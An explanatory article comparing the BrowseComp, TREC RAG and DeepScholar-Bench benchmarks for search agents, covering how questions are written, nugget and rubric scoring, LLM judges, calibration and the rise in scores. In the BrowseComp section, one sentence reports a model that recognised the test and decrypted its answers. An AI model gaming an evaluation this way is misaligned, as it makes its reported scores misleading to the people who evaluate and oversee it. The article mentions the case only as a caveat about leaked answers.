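# Benchmarks for deep research and multi-source question answering: TREC RAG, DeepScholar-Bench and BrowseComp compared

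## What is tested, and the kinds of answer asked for

Benchmarks for deep research and multi-source question answering test AI systems that search many documents and answer from what they find. Each benchmark has a set of queries, a place to search and a way of scoring the answers. BrowseComp, TREC RAG and DeepScholar-Bench differ most in the kind of answer they require. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, requires one short string, such as a name or a date, that a grader can check immediately. TREC RAG is part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year. It requires a cited answer of several hundred words, and graders count the facts in it. DeepScholar-Bench, from researchers at Stanford University and UC Berkeley, requires the related-work section of a research paper, which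 surveys and cites earlier studies.

### How a search agent works

These benchmarks test search agents, which are language models that issue searches, read the results and decide what to search next. Yu, Tang and colleagues reduce this job to three actions in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026): search, fetch a page, and stop.

Suppose a user asks how pay for college athletes in the United States has changed. The agent sends a query, such as "college athlete pay court ruling", to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, web address and snippet of text. The search tool in *BrowseConf* (2025), a paper on web agents, returns ten Google results per query. If the snippets lack the detail the agent needs, it fetches the full text of a page. That text may mention a lawsuit that wasn't in the first query, and the agent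 then searches for the lawsuit by name. The agent repeats these steps until it decides it has enough evidence or reaches a step limit, and then writes the answer.

An agent may search many times to write one report. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe seven agents they entered in TREC RAG 2026, whose averages ranged from 11.7 to 33.7 searches per report. The agent that searched most covered the fewest facts, but it also ran on different language models from the leading agents, so the gap in coverage can't be attributed to the number of searches alone.

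An agent can fail in different ways at each step. It may rely on snippets without opening the page, overlook evidence it has already retrieved, repeat a query that keeps returning nothing useful, or stop before it has the evidence it needs. Yu and colleagues point out that a score for the final answer does not show which step caused a wrong answer or whether a right one came from faulty reasoning.

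Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the general method of fetching documents and then writing an answer from them. A simple RAG system searches once, using the user's own words, and writes from the results. A search agent is a RAG system that chooses its searches as it goes. Deep research is a long, many-step search that ends in a cited report. According to Yu and colleagues, the main difficulty in deep research is organising the material and reconciling sources that disagree, whereas for an agent looking for a single fact, the difficulty is mostly in finding it.

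### From short facts to reports

In 2003, assessors in TREC's question-answering track graded some answers by nuggets, small facts that a good answer should contain. In 2024, the organisers of the TREC RAG Track set tasks in ranking passages, writing an answer from a supplied list of passages, and doing both. By 2025, several companies offered deep-research products; *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity. BrowseComp and DeepScholar-Bench both date from that year, when TREC RAG also replaced its short, keyword-style queries with requests several sentences long.

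Older tests had stopped distinguishing between systems that could browse the web. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 short questions about facts that are hard to remember but easy to look up, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports that, with web search, GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA and GPT-4o mini scored 88%. That gap is too small to tell the models apart well, and some of the remaining 10% is probably error in the test itself. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaning of the set that, at one stage, removed 145 of 1,218 questions because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. Earlier filters had favoured hard questions, so the share of such questions in the whole set may be lower.

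According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, OpenAI described SimpleQA as saturated for models with fast browsing tools. Haas and colleagues intend the cleaned version for models without tools, so that it measures what a model remembers. When that version was released, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100.

### One information need in three formats

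TREC calls a query of several sentences a narrative. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) follows one narrative through the whole evaluation. The narrative's imagined author is interested in the effect of sport on society, especially athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and in how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. This narrative could be answered in any of the three answer formats.

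#### A question with one short answer

A single-answer question has one correct answer, a short string. An example about athletes' pay is "Which basketball player won a US college championship in the 1990s, later sold cars, and sued the governing body of college sport over the use of his likeness in a video game?" The answer is Ed O'Bannon. Real BrowseComp questions are much harder because their writers start from a fact and choose clues that each fit very many candidates.

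The grader checks whether the answer matches the reference. An agent may word the name differently, such as "Edward O'Bannon", or include it in a longer paragraph, so the grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test of the same type, the judge receives the question, the response and the correct answer, and returns yes or no. If it returns yes for 60 of 100 answers, the score is 60%. If three of those 60 are wrong and the judge rejected no correct answers, the true score is 57%.

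Such a grader checks the answer but not how the agent reached it, so a correct answer does not establish that the agent searched well. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 80 BrowseComp questions to a fixed, stored collection of documents and ran the model GPT-6.1 Sol on them once with search and once without. The model answered 85.0% correctly with search and 52.5% without, so it did not need search for about half of the questions. Even with search, the documents it retrieved supported only 75.5% of the intermediate facts that link the clues to the answers.

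#### A narrative scored by nuggets

In the TREC format, the system receives the whole narrative and writes an answer with citations. Graders check the answer against a list of points called nuggets. A good answer must contain the vital nuggets, while okay nuggets help but can be left out. For the sports narrative, one vital nugget is that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial, and one okay nugget is that major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise. They mark each nugget as fully supported, partly supported or absent.

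The resulting score is a form of recall, the share of the relevant information that a system found. An answer that states 6 of 10 nuggets has a recall of 0.6. Precision is the share of what a system returned that was relevant. If an agent retrieves 10 documents and 4 are relevant, its precision is 0.4.

Recall depends heavily on whether the grader counts documents or facts. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, submitted an average of 57.5 documents per narrative, with a precision of 0.455 and a recall of 0.118. Yet on the 25 narratives for which human assessors wrote nuggets, the documents their system found received 0.910 of the available credit for facts. This is probably because many documents repeat the same information. Irankhah and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.6% of the documents in the corpus have a duplicate, and different documents can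 also state the same fact.

Some graders use a rubric instead of nuggets. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each with its own score. The criteria can include form, such as organisation or whether the writer followed the instructions. In their own tests before submission, Zendel and colleagues used rubrics of about 31 criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points.

Nugget recall counts only the nuggets on the list, so an answer with all ten nuggets and three false statements scores the same as an answer with the ten nuggets alone. Separate checks of citation support, meaning whether the cited source backs the sentence that cites it, can catch some of those false statements. Nugget recall also doesn't measure readability. On a 2026 narrative about school safety, one of the agents from Zendel and colleagues covered 83% of the listed items and another covered 33%. Human assessors who compared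 whole answers side by side preferred the second agent's answer in 13 of its 14 comparisons and the first agent's in 6 of 14.

#### A long cited text

In DeepScholar-Bench, the system is given the abstract of a recent paper and has to find earlier research on the subject, write the related-work section and cite its sources. For the sports example, the abstract might come from an economics paper on pay for college athletes. The first dataset drew on 63 computer-science papers, but Patel and colleagues have since built a larger one that includes economics.

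The system's text is compared with an exemplar, which is the paper's published, human-written related-work section. Exemplars in the first dataset cite 23 sources on average. A grader can check whether the system's text contains the same main facts, cites the same important sources and is at least as well organised as the exemplar. The grader can also open the cited pages and see whether they support the sentences.

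Comparison with one expert's text cannot show whether a different selection of studies would have served just as well. Patel and colleagues accept this and call the exemplar's sources "one reasonable reference set" among many. Finding an important study that the paper's writers missed does not raise a system's score for covering the exemplar's references, though it may raise other parts of the score.

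### Comparing graders, and the tests side by side

All three formats use LLM judges, so it matters whether a judge ranks systems as people would. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six systems make 15 pairs, so tau is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.60 if the rankings disagree on 3 pairs and (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33 if they disagree on 5. Zendel and colleagues found values from 0.33 to 0.60 when they compared their automatic ranking of six agents with the official TREC scores. TREC Auto-Judge, which evaluates LLM judges, also uses tau to compare them with official leaderboards.

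The table shows the main differences between the benchmarks. The two editions of TREC RAG have separate rows because the organisers changed the corpus and more than doubled the length limit. The 2025 corpus, MS MARCO V2.1, has 10,960,555 documents, according to TREC RAG Track's *TREC 2025 RAG Corpus*. Its successor, ClimbMix, is about fifty times as large, with 553 million documents according to Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues and about 563 million according to Zendel and colleagues.

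| Benchmark | Query | Where the system searches | Length of the answer | Source of the standard answer | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 questions, each with one correct answer | Live web | A short string | The person who wrote the question | Match with the reference answer |
| TREC RAG 2025 | 105 narratives, usually two or three sentences | Fixed corpus: MS MARCO V2.1 | Up to 400 words, with citations | Nuggets that language models extract from relevant documents; NIST assessors edit some of the lists | Vital nuggets fully stated, aspects of the narrative covered, citation support |
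| TREC RAG 2026 | 119 narratives of 13 to 206 words | Fixed corpus: ClimbMix | Up to 1,024 words, with citations | Human-written rubrics for 17 narratives; human-written and automatic nuggets for 25 others | Rubric items or nuggets fully stated, human side-by-side preference, citation support |
| DeepScholar-Bench (June 2025 dataset) | 63 paper abstracts | Live web | A related-work section; exemplars have at most 1,000 words | The related-work section of the published paper | Seven metrics for content, sources and citations |

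The two TREC editions also differ in whether they test writing separately from searching. In 2025 a team could skip the search and write from a ranked list of passages that the organisers supplied, so scores on that task reflected only the writing. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 announced such a task, but Irankhah and colleagues report that the organisers later removed it. Every team now has to find its own evidence, so a low score for a 2026 answer may come from poor searching, poor writing or both.

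## Questions with one checkable answer: BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can keep searching until it finds a hard-to-find fact. OpenAI's human trainers wrote all 1,266 questions by working backwards from the answers. According to InfoQ, a trainer chose a fact with a short, indisputable answer that would not change over time. The trainer then wrote a question, usually from several broad clues, that made the fact "hard to find but easy to verify".

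### Building a question

The trainers controlled the difficulty of each question in three ways:

- They confirmed that GPT-4o could not solve it, with or without browsing, and that OpenAI o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent also failed.
- They ran five different Google searches and confirmed that none of them showed the answer on the first page of results.
- They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes.

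Here is an example with a made-up novel and made-up people. Suppose a trainer starts from a novel called *The Salt Ledger*. It came out in 1987 and is the only novel by its author, a pharmacist whose father kept a lighthouse. Its English translator later became a member of parliament. A question that named the author would take one search to answer. The trainer therefore leaves out every name, widens the year to a decade and asks for the title:

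"A pharmacist whose father kept a lighthouse wrote only one novel, which came out in the 1980s. The person who translated it into English later became a member of parliament. What is the title of the novel?"

Thousands of novels came out in the 1980s, and few websites record what novelists' fathers did for a living. Searching for the question's words is unlikely to return the book. But anyone who has the title can check it in a few minutes with an obituary of the author, a library catalogue and the translator's page on a parliament's website.

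An agent would probably begin with the translator, because parliaments publish biographies of their members and few members have been literary translators. Its searches might produce six names. For each one, the agent looks up the person's translations, keeps the novels from the 1980s and searches for their authors. One author is a pharmacist who wrote three novels, so the agent drops that candidate. Another is a pharmacist whose only novel is *The Salt Ledger*. The agent then searches for this author's name with the word "lighthouse" and finds an obituary in a local newspaper that confirms the last detail, so it can stop and answer.

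The agent could also have settled for the pharmacist with three novels, or given up. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes both kinds of failure on questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents. A web-search agent that had to search before answering failed on 63 questions. In 33 of them, it found no source that met every constraint and declined to answer, which counted as wrong. In the other 30, it typically settled on a candidate that met only some of the constraints.

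### Grading the answer and the stated confidence

The agent must return an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) reprints the grading instructions and reuses them for a similar test in Chinese. The LLM judge extracts the final answer from the response, or records "None" if there isn't one, and explains whether any difference from the reference answer matters. It then marks the answer correct or incorrect.

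The judge may accept a number that is off by a small margin, but must mark any ambiguous or inconsistent answer incorrect. Its instructions also forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. So "*The Salt Ledger*, 1987" would pass, and "either *The Salt Ledger* or *Harbour Glass*" should fail. The choice of judge seems to matter little with answers this short. *HyperBrowseComp* reports that changing the judge moved a model's overall score by at most 0.80 percentage points.

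The judge also records the stated confidence, which goes into a second score, the calibration error. This is the average gap between how sure a system is and how often it is right. If a system is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, the gap for those answers is zero. Zhou and colleagues sort the answers into five bins by confidence, each 20 percentage points wide. They take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and weight it by the bin's share of all answers:

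ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |acc(i) − conf(i)|

nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i, N is the total number of answers, acc(i) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(i) is their average confidence. The table shows an example with ten answers, which fall into three of the bins.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
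| 90% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 50 points | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 17 points | 0.3 × 17 = 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

The calibration error is 25 + 5 + 2 = 32%. Most of it comes from the five answers the system gave with 90% confidence.

A system can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. If it is always 5% confident and is right 5% of the time, its error is zero. The error can also be high because responses leave out their confidence. The judge records a missing confidence as 100%, so a system that never states one and gets 30% of its answers right has an error of 70%. Checking how many responses left it out helps show whether a high error comes from overconfidence or from missing values.

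### Human searchers and the first agents

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a trial in which people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before they could give up. The same project hired people to write new questions of this type, and applicants qualified by solving two out of ten BrowseComp questions.

At launch, OpenAI tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 without browsing, and GPT-4o and Deep Research with it. InfoQ reports that Deep Research solved around half of the questions and did much better than every other model. GPT-4o was far behind even with browsing, so access to a search tool was not enough to do well. The comparison was not neutral, however, because the trainers had kept only questions that GPT-4o and o1 failed, which pushed those models' scores towards zero. They had also filtered out questions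 that an early version of Deep Research could solve, so its score may have been somewhat higher on unfiltered questions.

### More searching and repeated attempts

An agent's score depends heavily on how much computation it is allowed. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, compared four models with limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, reaching 89.0% with the 25-turn limit.

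During a long search, the results may outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The agent then has to shorten or discard earlier material, and the method it uses can change the score. Steel.dev, which makes browser tools for agents, keeps a leaderboard with notes on these settings. Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% when it condensed earlier results and 78.6% when it discarded the history. The difference was smaller for Kimi K3, which has a million-token window. It scored 90.4% with the full window and 91.2% when it compacted its history after 300,000 tokens.

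Another way to use more computation is to run the agent on the same question several times and combine the answers, most simply by a vote. Suppose an agent finds *The Salt Ledger* in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong titles are all different. If it makes five attempts and returns the most common title, the right one wins whenever it comes up at least twice. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.66, so voting raises accuracy on this question from 40% to at least 66%. Voting helps less, or can lower accuracy, if the agent keeps making the same mistake.

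Stated confidence can correct some of those votes. Suppose one attempt returns *The Salt Ledger* with 90% confidence, two return *Harbour Glass* with 40% and 35%, and the other two return different titles with 20% and 10%. A plain vote picks *Harbour Glass*, but a vote weighted by confidence picks *The Salt Ledger*, by 90 to 75, and so does taking the most confident answer. Both methods can work even if the percentages are far too high, as long as right answers tend to get higher percentages than wrong ones. BrowseComp questions suit these methods because an agent that has the right answer can usually confirm it against the clues.

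*LiveBrowseComp* reports results for two models that show the most such methods could gain from four attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 61.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly in an average attempt, and 69.8% correctly in at least one of its four attempts. The figures for MiniMax M2.5 were 60.4% and 73.0%. Choosing perfectly among the four answers would have added 8.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12.6 for MiniMax M2.5, and a real vote would have added less.

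Developers also report scores for several agents working together on a question. The gain over a single agent ranges from 1.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, with four agents in parallel, to 5.3 points for Claude Mythos 5.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The table shows how quickly the scores rose. The figures for 2025 agents other than GPT-5.2 Pro come from Wizwand's collection of results, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. The rest are developers' own figures, most of which also appear on Steel.dev's leaderboard. R&D World (2026) gives the same scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, taken from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it issues with its models.

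| Reported | System | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | |
| Early 2026, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
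| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | |

The best score for a single agent rose by 34 points between Deep Research and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by less than 6 points in the following seven months. The four best models in the table are within 1.1 points of one another, a difference that chance could produce. BrowseComp can still identify weak search agents, but it no longer distinguishes among the strongest ones. Small models have also caught up. Steel.dev lists 84.0% for AREX-2, a research agent whose model has 27 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

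OpenAI was still reporting BrowseComp scores in September 2026. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes scores for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but not for Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The only Gemini model among the leaderboard's 28 best results is 3.1 Pro, from February. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the scores above are for earlier models.

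Scores from different testers are hard to compare. *LiveBrowseComp* gave every model the same search tools and limits, and did not let any model summarise or discard its history. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0% under these conditions, while Google reported 85.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1%, while OpenAI reported 82.7%. Comparing a developer's score for one model with an outside tester's score for another could easily put the models in the wrong order. Some of the developers' points may also come from leaked answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

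### The same method in Chinese

BrowseComp's questions are all in English. Zhou and colleagues built a Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and wrote its questions from scratch because they expected translation to fail. The Chinese web has no close equivalent of sites such as IMDb, and a translated question can often be answered with a simple keyword search. Information on the Chinese web is also spread over separate platforms that search engines index poorly.

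Ten contributors with master's or doctoral degrees chose facts from 11 fields, such as film, medicine and law, and worked backwards from them to questions, as OpenAI's trainers had. One question asks for a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead's husband comes from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared on a famous New Year's gala six years later. The answer is *Love of Parents*.

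The writers tried three keyword combinations on each of three search engines, Baidu, Bing and Google. If the answer appeared on a first page of results, they revised the question. Other contributors then tried to answer the resulting 480 questions with a search engine in ten minutes, and the team removed 76 as too easy. For the remaining 404, the team collected answers from five AI systems and checked by hand whether any alternative answer also met all the constraints. They removed the 115 questions that had such an answer and kept 289.

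Results in 2025 resembled those in English. OpenAI's Deep Research led with 42.9% and had a calibration error of 9%, compared with 37% to 80% for the other 23 systems. Products that searched in several rounds did better than those that searched once. Doubao's deep-search mode scored 26.0% and Perplexity 22.6%, while three single-round products scored between 7.6% and 12.2%. These products also used different language models, so the number of rounds may explain only part of the gap.

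Surprisingly, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% without web access but only 7.6% with it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages displaced correct knowledge. They told the models without web access, but not the search products, to answer from their own knowledge instead of declining, which may also have contributed.

Chinese scores have also risen since then. In *LiveBrowseComp*, 11 models using common search tools scored between 62.3% and 79.2% on BrowseComp-ZH. The backwards method evidently works in another language if native speakers write the questions and test them on local search engines. It also has the same weaknesses there. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the second-best score, 29.1%, even though it could not browse.

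### Objections and replies

The writer starts from the answer, so that answer is sure to fit the clues, but others may fit too. If a second pharmacist whose father kept a lighthouse had written one novel in the 1980s, and its translator had also entered parliament, an agent that found that novel would get no credit. Zhou and colleagues found other valid answers for 28% of their difficult questions, and they could find only those that the five AI systems had proposed. BrowseComp's three difficulty controls don't check for other valid answers, so some of its questions probably have more than one.

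Reviewers can reduce the problem by adding a clue that rules out other answers without helping a searcher find the right one. *HyperBrowseComp* calls such a clue a fingerprint, such as a book having exactly 13 illustrations of cats. BrowseComp's high scores now limit how serious the problem can be there. If several copies of Claude Mythos 5 matched the reference answer on 93.3% of the questions, then at most 6.7% have a reference answer that an agent cannot reach. Leaked answers would weaken that argument, and an agent may also happen to find the reference answer when two answers are valid.

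Another criticism is that BrowseComp's questions are unlike those people ask search agents. Users usually name what they are interested in, and often want an explanation or a comparison. *HyperBrowseComp* describes the questions as typically "trivia-like". OpenAI largely concedes the point. In remarks quoted by InfoQ, it compares BrowseComp to programming contests, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding agents, and says that persistence and creativity in finding information are a core ability.

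That reply is reasonable if the ability carries over to other searches, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% on BrowseComp but 25.53% on HyperBrowseComp, which has 423 questions in 13 languages. The best of the five models tested on HyperBrowseComp scored 31.68%. About 64% of its questions require a video, a scanned document or another source that is not plain text, and the agents had at most 25 steps in the two main set-ups. The low scores are therefore partly due to skills and limits that BrowseComp does not test. Still, they show that an agent with a high BrowseComp score can fail at many other searches for a single fact.

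The most serious objection is that a model may guess the right answer instead of finding it by searching. It may recognise *The Salt Ledger* from the clues and use the web only to confirm it, or not use it at all. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without tools, giving each four attempts at every BrowseComp question. The models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. On BrowseComp-ZH, Kimi K2.6 did so for 62.0% of the questions. These figures are higher than a single attempt would give, but they agree with the result from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, whose model needed no search for about half of its questions.

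The researchers also studied how agents search with tools. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. When the researchers removed every supporting document from the collection but left the search tool in place, the average score over four attempts fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models with no tools.

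*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this fall as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The fall could also reflect caution. The remaining documents were irrelevant or deliberately misleading, and an agent that drops a guess after finding no support for it is being careful, although the test counts this as a failure. Searching from a good guess is not a fault either, since human experts do the same. But anyone using BrowseComp to measure how well an agent searches needs to know how many points came from memory. The simplest check is to run the same questions without tools and report both scores.

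A test can also ask about facts that are too new for the model to know. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each with at least one clue from the 90 days before the test was built. Without tools, no model scored above 2% on them. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the new questions do not seem harder for someone who has to look everything up.

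*LiveBrowseComp* goes further and argues that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance on its own. Its scores give only modest support for that. Among 11 models, 10 of the 55 pairs change order between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp (Kendall's tau 0.64). Nearly as many change order between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, with 8 reversals and one tie (tau 0.69). A few models do move a long way. DeepSeek v3.2 was last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp, ahead of GLM 5.1, which had beaten it by 16.6 points on BrowseComp.

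## Scoring an answer by the facts it contains: TREC RAG

A BrowseComp answer is right or wrong as a whole. A narrative like the one about sport requires many facts, and an answer may state only some of them. TREC RAG's graders therefore use a list of facts, called nuggets, and count how many each answer states. In 2003, a TREC assessor wrote each list by hand and checked every answer against it. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses language models for both steps.

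### The tasks in 2024 and 2025

The 301 queries used in 2024 came from Bing's search logs. They were short questions that kept the users' spelling, such as "what target stors's policies for shoplifting". In 2025, the organisers replaced them with 105 narratives of two or three sentences.

Both editions used MS MARCO V2.1, a collection of web pages. The organisers cut the pages into 113,520,750 passages called segments. Each segment has ten sentences and shares five with the next, so a fact at the edge of one segment is usually well inside another. Systems return and cite these segments instead of whole pages.

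Teams could enter four tasks in 2025:

- **Retrieval:** rank the 100 best segments for each narrative.
- **Augmented generation:** write an answer from a ranked list of up to 100 segments that the organisers supply.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation:** search the collection and write an answer.
- **Relevance judgment:** grade how well given segments address a narrative, as a human assessor would.

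The TREC RAG Track (2025) guidelines limit an answer to 400 words. The system divides its answer into sentences and lists the segments that support each sentence, strongest first. NIST received 46 runs for retrieval, 25 for augmented generation, 51 for the full task and 36 for relevance judgment.

To make the list for augmented generation, the organisers searched with two models. SPLADE-v3 matches weighted words, and Arctic-Embed-L compares meanings as vectors. The organisers merged the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. In the version that Irankhah and colleagues use, a document gets 1 / (60 + rank) from each ranking, and documents are sorted by their total. A document in third place in both rankings gets 2/63 = 0.0317. One in first and tenth place gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so it ranks slightly lower. Finally, a language model reordered the 1,000 best segments, and the organisers kept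 the top 100.

### Writing narratives and grading documents

Real requests of this length were hard to find and slow to write by hand, so the organisers took groups of related search queries and automatically turned each group into a narrative. The queries behind the sports narrative included "Are professional athletes overpaid?" and "How does professional sports influence culture?"

This is quick, but it combines the interests of several searchers into those of one imaginary person. One narrative in the guidelines is a request for information about how the Industrial Revolution began, Henry Ford, migration, robotics and extended reality. Few people would want all of that in 400 words. A system that covers every part of such a request is good at following a long specification, but real users may not need that.

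The organisers then divided each narrative into sub-narratives, each covering one aspect of it. GPT-4.1 nano drafted a list from the narrative and the original queries, GPT-4.1 removed overlaps, and people reviewed the result and edited it where necessary. The prompts allowed at most ten sub-narratives of up to 12 words each. The sports narrative has nine, including "Athlete compensation issues", "Inclusion in sports" and "How equipment affects sport popularity".

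Assessors use the sub-narratives to grade each segment from 0 to 4:

- 0: unrelated to the narrative
- 1: on the subject, but answers no part of the narrative
- 2: answers one sub-narrative
- 3: answers two or three
- 4: answers four or more

Upadhyay and colleagues give two examples for the sports narrative. A passage from a student essay that describes sport as a mirror of a society's values gets a 2 because it deals only with the effect of sport on society. A passage that moves from college scholarships to racial integration, television money and naming rights gets a 4. Broader passages therefore score higher. A segment that explains athletes' pay thoroughly can get no more than a 2, even if it would be the most useful source for that part of the answer.

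### From documents to nuggets

AutoNuggetizer turns the graded segments into a list of facts and checks answers against it. The 2025 version works as follows:

1. It collects every segment with a grade of 1 or higher.
2. Four language models write candidate nuggets from these segments, each on its own: GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 Thinking 32B.
3. GPT-4.1 merges the four lists and removes repeats.
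4. The program labels each nugget vital or okay.
5. GPT-4.1 reads an answer alongside the nuggets and marks each nugget as fully, partly or not stated.
6. GPT-4.1 matches each nugget to a sub-narrative, and adds a new sub-narrative if none fits.

An answer can state a nugget in different words. For the 2024 question about African rulers and the triangle trade, one vital nugget was that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. A sample answer from GPT-4o says they received "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe", which should earn credit for that nugget.

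That list has nine vital and six okay nuggets, and repeats among them can distort a score. One vital nugget is that African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves, and another is that they captured slaves in raids and wars. A single sentence about captives taken in raids and wars could earn both, or 22% of the vital credit. The merging step in 2025 is meant to prevent this, but it depends on GPT-4.1 recognizing that two nuggets mean nearly the same thing.

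People can take over some of the steps. In the fully automatic setting, language models write and label the nuggets and mark the answers. In the middle setting, NIST assessors edit the nuggets before GPT-4.1 marks the answers. They reword unclear nuggets, split those that contain several facts, change labels and match the nuggets to sub-narratives. In the most manual setting, the assessors also mark the answers. Language models still draft the nuggets in this setting, so a fact they missed is likely to stay missing unless an assessor thinks of it.

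### Strict vital recall and sub-narrative coverage

The main score is strict vital recall, the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully states:

strict vital recall = number of vital nuggets fully stated / number of vital nuggets

The second score is sub-narrative coverage. An answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully states at least one nugget that belongs to it, whether vital or okay:

sub-narrative coverage = number of sub-narratives covered / number of sub-narratives

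A run's score is the average over all narratives. The table shows five nuggets for the sports narrative and the marks one answer received.

| Nugget | Label | Sub-narrative | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation issues | Fully stated |
| Events such as the Olympics and the World Cup foster national pride | Vital | Sports and cultural influence | Partly stated |
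| Business interests shape athletes' pay, media rights and management structures | Vital | Business influences in sports | Partly stated |
| Sport fosters social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Societal impact of sports | Fully stated |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Okay | Business influences in sports | Not stated |

The answer fully states one of the three vital nuggets, so its strict vital recall is 1/3. If partial matches earned half credit, the score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 2/3. The answer covers two of the four sub-narratives in the table, pay and the effect on society, so its coverage is 2/4. Its coverage of the effect on society comes from an okay nugget, which doesn't count toward strict vital recall.

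Because partial matches get no credit, the score depends on how the writer of the list divides the facts. The nugget about business interests covers pay, media rights and management structures. Suppose the answer mentions only the first two, so it gets no credit for that nugget. If an assessor splits the nugget into three vital ones, the list has five nuggets and the answer fully states three of them, so the same answer's recall rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

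Coverage is usually the higher of the two scores, since one fact is enough to cover a sub-narrative. An answer with one well-chosen fact on every sub-narrative has a coverage of 1, even if it leaves out most of the vital nuggets. A large gap between the scores therefore suggests that the answer covers many sub-narratives but includes few facts on each.

### Results for 2025

NIST assessors chose 22 of the 105 narratives to judge by their own preference, so these are not a random sample. They marked the answers of 20 runs on these narratives by hand. The best run, from the RMIT-IR team, had a strict vital recall of 0.39 and a sub-narrative coverage of 0.70. The median recall was 0.25, and the lowest-scoring run had a recall of 0.06 and a coverage of 0.16. The best answers touched on most aspects of a request but still left out most of the vital facts, probably in part because of the 400-word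 limit.

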